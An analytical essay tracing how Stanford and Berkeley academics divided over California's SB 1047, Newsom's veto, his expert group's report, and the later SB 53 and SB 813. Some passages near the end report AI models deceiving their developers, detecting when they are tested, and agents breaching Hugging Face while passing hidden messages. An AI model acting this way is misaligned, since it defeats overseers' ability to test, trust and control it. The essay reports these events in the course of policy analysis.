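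Nine of the twelve academics took the position their research field would suggest, with those who study how to keep AI under control supporting the bill and the others opposing it. Yu, Farid and Saxenian were the exceptions. The pattern was stronger among junior researchers. Several of the Berkeley doctoral students who signed the supporting letter, including Rachel Freedman, Cassidy Laidlaw, Micah Carroll and Erik Jenner, worked at CHAI. Romil Bhardwaj, the only Berkeley student who signed the veto letter, came from Stoica's lab. People may have mostly agreed with their own research group, rather than with their wider field or university.

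Research field explains less about the best-known scientists' positions on the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but LeCun signed the veto letter while the other two asked Newsom to sign the bill. Some AI safety researchers signed neither letter, including Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who helped Russell start CHAI.

Gonzalez and Ganguli cited dependence on open models as their reason for opposing the bill, and Stoica's lab has repeatedly built new models from ones that companies gave away. But the academics who supported the bill depended on open models too. In the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, they told Newsom that many of them used open-weight models every day and that such models made some kinds of research easier. They compared their field with others in which scientists sometimes decide that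 a line of research is too risky to continue. Both groups needed open models, but they disagreed about whether to accept a loss. Dependence on open models also explains little about the positions of Lemley, a lawyer, or Recht, whose published comments were about concentrated power.

Six of the eight opponents had a company or clients with something at stake in AI, as did one of the four supporters, Farid. Predicting each person's position from these ties gives the right answer for nine of the twelve, or ten if Farid doesn't count because the bill would not have affected his business. The two exceptions are then Recht and Ganguli, who opposed the bill without such ties. This is the best score, but the difference between nine and ten is a single person, and the twelve are only those who chose to speak.

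The rule works less well for people outside the table. Musk supported the bill although it was likely to regulate his company xAI, and he called the decision a "tough call". Company ties also tend to go with other things that could affect a person's position. A professor who has started three companies has probably seen more of what legal costs do to a small firm, and may oppose the bill for that reason even if they don't expect to lose money.

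Research grants are an even weaker predictor of professors' positions on the bill than company shares. In 2016, Open Philanthropy named seven professors who would help Russell with CHAI, and only one of them, Selman, signed the letter supporting the bill. It later gave $775,000 to support Dragan's lab and about $2.6 million to buy computing power for the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, another Berkeley professor, but neither Dragan nor Steinhardt signed. It had also funded the safety research of Percy Liang at Stanford, who co-wrote the proposal for evidence-based policy with Li and Stoica in September 2024.

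A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's argument, but it doesn't refute the argument. Marcus disputed Li's account of the bill point by point, and ended by telling her that he was sure she had written in good faith. Her claim about the kill switch was wrong because of the bill's definitions, not because she had started a company. She was right that a public university model could cross the threshold, regardless of Andreessen Horowitz's investment. Opponents who objected to Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan still had to explain what was wrong with requiring an audit, both before and after he gave the shares away.

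## The veto, the joint report and the laws that followed

Politicians used the professors' reputations more than their arguments. Journalists had nicknamed Fei-Fei Li the "godmother of AI" and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio two of its "godfathers", so each side of the SB 1047 debate could point to a famous scientist. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked Li to help work out what California should do instead. A year later, she and Stuart Russell both spoke well of the same law.

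### How politicians used the professors

The day after Li's article appeared, CalChamber's *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* summarised it for business readers. Li repeated her criticism onstage at Stanford, according to Industry Insider's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. In mid-August, former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi cited Li in opposing the bill, which Pelosi called "well-intentioned but ill informed". Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, described Pelosi and her California colleagues as siding with Li.

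Eight of those colleagues, all Democrats, had asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill. They argued that the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Four days later, two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote to the Speaker of the State Assembly. Their letter (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024) did not mention Li and relied on published research and on the scientists and lawyers on their committee's staff.

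Some of that research came from Stanford. Lofgren and Eshoo claimed that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked a report of emergent abilities in language models, and cited a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. The three had argued that many apparently sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the same models improve smoothly when testers give partial credit. This doesn't show that models lack the abilities. If abilities grow smoothly, it should be easier to predict what the next model can do, which slightly helps the case for a law that requires testing.

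Supporters of the bill appealed to authority more openly. Responding to the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office called Hinton and Bengio the two most cited AI researchers of all time. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the members of Congress by the bill's co-sponsor Encode Justice, Gandhi told them to listen first to "the experts who laid the very foundation for the field". That advice doesn't settle the dispute, because Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed the bill. So did Li, who built ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that helped to start the modern boom in neural networks.

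Gandhi made better use of AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor. Opponents had predicted that companies would leave California, and Saxenian answered that the region's technology industry "isn't going away because of reasonable regulation". Her opinion should count for more on this question than Hinton's or Li's, because she has spent her career studying Silicon Valley's economy.

Wiener argued mostly from other evidence. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, his reply to Lofgren, Wiener (2024) cited the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt and the AI companies' own warnings about weapons. He also argued that a state had to act because Congress, apart from banning TikTok, had not passed a major technology law since computers used floppy disks. Lofgren and Eshoo replied that they had previously defended California's privacy laws against federal override, but that AI was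 different because only the federal government could negotiate with other countries about it.

The two members of Congress did support the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute, and both provisions reappeared in the law that Newsom signed a year later.

### Newsom's reasons and Li's

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill. First, it covered models according to their cost and the computation used to train them, which he argued could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Second, it did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. Third, he wanted rules to follow from an "empirical trajectory analysis",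 meaning evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

Newsom and Li both feared that the bill would hold back innovation, and both thought it neglected the settings where AI was already affecting people. But Newsom did not mention Li's most distinctive objections in his veto message, which were about liability for other people's misuse, the shutdown requirement, open models and university research.

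On 17 September, twelve days before the veto, Newsom expressed concern about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to the law firm Covington & Burling. It's unclear why he left this concern out of his veto message.

Newsom's point about small models conflicts with Li's position. She worried that the bill would reach too far, whereas someone who fears small models would want a law to cover more of them. Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are compatible if Newsom wanted a law that covered dangerous uses of any model and left harmless uses of large ones alone. Andrew Ng and Russell Wald held roughly that view, as they wanted governments to regulate uses or effects.

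Newsom's demand for evidence was closer to the view of the University of California researchers who had called AI risk forecasting unscientific. It also resembled the September proposal for evidence-based policy by Li, Ion Stoica and others. Lofgren and Eshoo had made a similar complaint in August, so he may not have taken the idea from the professors.

Newsom also rejected some of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, whereas Li had asked for uniform rules and Mark Lemley had wanted national or global ones. On the same day Newsom signed SB 896, which required the state's Office of Emergency Services to study threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including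 those that could cause mass casualties.

### How much Li influenced the veto

Little is publicly known about Li's part in the veto. She published her article on 6 August, the bill's opponents circulated it, and Newsom gave her a leading role in his expert group on the day he vetoed the bill. Brice reported the appointment alongside her opposition to the bill and her startup's funding, and many readers will have inferred that she persuaded him.

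There is no direct evidence that Li influenced the veto. Newsom's veto message doesn't name her or any other academic. Roll Call's list of critics who had urged a veto includes Google, Mozilla and eight House Democrats, but not Li. Given the pressure from his own party and the state's largest companies, Newsom could easily have vetoed the bill even if Li had never written about it.

Another explanation for the appointment is an existing partnership. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) describes the group as building on a partnership that followed Newsom's executive order on AI of September 2023, five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. The state, Stanford and Berkeley had already held a summit together in May 2024 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit*,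 2024). Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, joined the group through the same partnership and had taken no well-known position on the bill.

Li's article probably helped less directly. It gave Pelosi and CalChamber a respected scientist to cite who was neither a company executive nor an investor writing for one. That would have made a veto easier to defend, whatever Newsom's own reasons were. Choosing her for the group was still a political decision, since Newsom could have appointed Russell as well and didn't.

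### The expert group

Li, Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li was from Stanford and Chayes from Berkeley, but the group stated in its *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) that its work did not represent their institutions' positions. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

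They published a draft of the joint report on 18 March 2025 and invited public comment (California Governor's Office, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader*, 2025). The final version followed on 17 June. According to Pasadena Now's *Newsom's New AI Report Could Shape Legislation* (2025), its recommendations on whistleblowers and independent audits matched the draft's.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) credits 23 writers, of whom 14 were from Stanford, five from Berkeley and four from Carnegie. The senior advisers included Daniel Ho and Percy Liang of Stanford and Dawn Song and Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley. Gonzalez had signed the letter asking Newsom for a veto, and was the only one of the Stanford and Berkeley leaders and advisers who had signed either of the September letters.

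The draft's reviewers were more balanced than its writers. Ten of the 24 reviewers worked at Berkeley and one at Stanford. They included Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had endorsed SB 1047 with Russell; David Evan Harris and Jessica Newman, two of the bill's Berkeley supporters; and Stoica, who had opposed it. Russell is not listed as a writer or a reviewer. Supporters of SB 1047 therefore had a chance to correct the draft, but opponents had more influence over what went into it.

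### What the group recommended

The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It did not argue for or against any particular bill. None of its eight principles dealt with liability or a shutdown capability, the parts of SB 1047 that Li had criticised most.

The group's main proposal was transparency. Companies told the public little about where they got their training data, how they kept their models secure, how they tested models before release, or what happened after that. It wanted legislators to require disclosure on such subjects and set clear standards for it, so that customers, researchers and legislators could compare companies.

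The group suggested two ways to check what AI companies disclose. Whistleblower protections would let employees report what their company had left out. Outside evaluators would test the models, and a legal "safe harbour" would protect them from being sued for it. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid some of the things safety testers have to do, such as trying to get a model to produce dangerous instructions. Unlike these evaluators, the auditor under SB 1047 would have been hired and paid by the company.

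The group also recommended a system for reporting harms after release, similar to what Wald had suggested in 2024. Existing agencies might already have the authority to act on many of the reports, and the reports would show where that authority fell short. The group was more accepting of thresholds than Newsom had been, calling them "often imperfect but necessary". It advised legislators to choose thresholds that suit a rule's purpose and to allow for changing what is measured as well as the number.

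In 2024 Li, one of the group's leaders, had not discussed the weapons and cyberattacks that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. In the joint report, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm, and that legislators did not have to wait for that harm before acting. They pointed out that people know a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode. They accepted predictions, simulations and comparisons with other industries as evidence. Their comparisons included tobacco companies, which had suppressed research on their products, and oil companies, which had known about climate change from internal studies. The group said it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

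Following an international scientific review led by Bengio, the joint report separated harms with clear evidence, such as scams and biased decisions, from harms with incomplete but growing evidence, including AI-assisted biological attacks, hacking and loss of control. Experts' estimates of when the second kind might occur ranged from a few months to decades away. The group told policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, as Li, Stoica and their co-authors had recommended in September 2024.

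But the joint report also concluded that the evidence that AI could contribute to weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the veto, and even in the three months since the report's draft. OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Several companies' models had shown signs of deceiving their developers, and some could detect when they were being tested, so a test might make a model look safer than it is.

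Most of these examples came from companies' own reports or written tests. The 2026 biology trial later suggested that written tests poorly predict what an amateur can do in a laboratory.

### SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener used the group's findings in his next bill, SB 53. In September 2025, his office promoted the bill with a release, *What They Are Saying*, that introduced Li as the "godmother of AI" and quoted her group's sentence about growing evidence of weapons risk. Thirteen months earlier, opponents of SB 1047 had used the same nickname for Li in arguing against him.

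The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations and as "much narrower than its predecessor". The table compares SB 53 with the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, plus costly fine-tunes | Over 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning |
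| **Companies with the main duties** | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| **Duties before release** | Write a safety protocol, test the model, take reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model |
| **Liability for harm** | Attorney General could seek damages from a careless developer | No new liability |
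| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| **Audits** | Independent audit every year | No requirement |
| **Incident reports** | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on severe safety risks |
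| **Largest penalties** | 10 percent of training computing cost, then 30 percent, where there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
| **CalCompute** | Plan due by 2026, if funded | Plan due by 2027, if funded |

Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for judging models by their size, yet SB 53 uses the same figure of 10^26 operations and adds a test of the company's size. Like SB 1047, it would miss a small, specialised, dangerous model. Newsom may have decided that a crude threshold was acceptable for a law that mostly requires companies to publish documents, but the threshold can't have been a decisive objection on its own. The change that mattered was to the consequences for companies. For the developer of a model just over the threshold, a first violation could have cost about $10 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

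SB 53 follows the group's recommendations on disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reports, but it is weaker on outside checking. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Companies must describe how far they use outside evaluators, but a company can truthfully say that it hardly uses any. The remaining checks are employees who come forward and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

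One provision in SB 53 goes beyond SB 1047 and addresses a concern that was fairly unusual in 2024. A company must tell the state if it finds that a model has deceived it about its safety controls in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 otherwise counts loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI's duty to report the breach would probably have depended on whether the agents' hidden messages amounted to deception. SB 1047 would probably have required a report either way.

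Three researchers from the two universities endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it: Russell, Newman, and Clark Barrett of the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Barrett hoped it would help balance "progress and prudence". When Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar wrote in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. They also asked for policy that kept America at the forefront of technology.

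Some companies' positions had also shifted. Anthropic had declined to explicitly support or oppose SB 1047, but its co-founder Jack Clark praised SB 53 as a "strong framework", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures*.

### SB 813

Russell had backed SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, five months before he endorsed SB 53. SB 813 proposed private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, made up of independent experts, civil society leaders and people from industry. California's Attorney General would accredit these bodies, which would write and publish safety standards for AI and assess developers against them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would get "certain legal protections under state law".

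Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill, published a letter of support dated 17 April with 21 signers. All four professors who had endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024 (Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell) signed it. Mark Nitzberg of CHAI and Alex Pentland of Stanford also signed.

SB 813 was a surprising bill for them to support. In 2024 they had argued that voluntary promises were too weak and that the threat of lawsuits would make companies careful. As it stood that April, SB 813 was voluntary and gave companies protection from some lawsuits in return for joining. It appealed to them because someone other than the developer would set the standard, whereas SB 1047 had each company write its own protocol, which nobody had to approve. Russell had wanted outside approval since at least 2023, and SB 813 offered a version of it to any company willing to accept it.

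Under SB 813, a company choosing its own regulator would have a reason to pick a lenient one, and a regulator that depended on companies joining would have a reason to be lenient. In his letter of August 2024, Russell had complained about regulators who let Boeing regulate itself. Preventing this under SB 813 would depend on whether the Attorney General refused or withdrew accreditation when an organisation's standards were too low.

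*Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, a news item from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, presented the letter as a sign that milder bills could win over opponents of SB 1047. The signatures don't show this at the two universities. Li, Ng, Wald, Lemley and Surya Ganguli of Stanford did not sign, and neither did Stoica, Gonzalez, Matei Zaharia or Ben Recht of Berkeley.

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, almost seventeen months after the letter. The professors endorsed the April 2025 text. Legislators often rewrite a bill heavily in that time, as they did with SB 1047, so the letter is not evidence that the professors approved of the final law, particularly its legal protections, where a small change in wording could matter a lot.

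### Who had moved by the end of 2025

Russell asked for less from California each year, but his opinion of the danger did not soften. He asked for licences in 2023, a duty of care in 2024, and disclosure and voluntary standards in 2025. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Most likely, he supported whatever bill had a chance of passing and kept asking for more elsewhere.

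Li's position on legislation changed less than it appears. SB 53 avoids most of what she objected to in SB 1047. It has no shutdown rule and no liability for what other people do with a model, and it includes a plan for public computing. It does nothing about bias or deepfakes, which she had also wanted the earlier bill to cover. In February 2025, before an international AI summit in Paris, she was still asking governments to base their rules on science rather than science fiction. Her views on severe risks do seem to have changed. In June 2025, she co-authored a report that treated AI-assisted weapons and loss of control as risks with growing evidence. The report had 22 other authors, so it's hard to say how much of that passage was hers.

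Stoica and Gonzalez had also asked for a veto of SB 1047. In 2025, Gonzalez advised the state's expert group, and Stoica co-wrote the *Science* article recommending that governments require safety disclosures from major AI companies. Neither role required them to accept liability for open models.

Ng did not change his position. In August 2024 he told KQED (*Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*) that SB 1047 would make AI less safe, because researchers study open models to find their problems. In mid-2025 he supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, arguing that legislators tend to write bad rules while a technology is new and poorly understood.

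Newsom's office released the final report of Li's group as an answer to that proposal, under the headline *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). More than 30 California legislators from both parties had already written to Congress in protest, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). Li's group took a milder line, wanting states to coordinate their rules so that companies did not face a patchwork, and to leave room for federal law with comparable consumer protections. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
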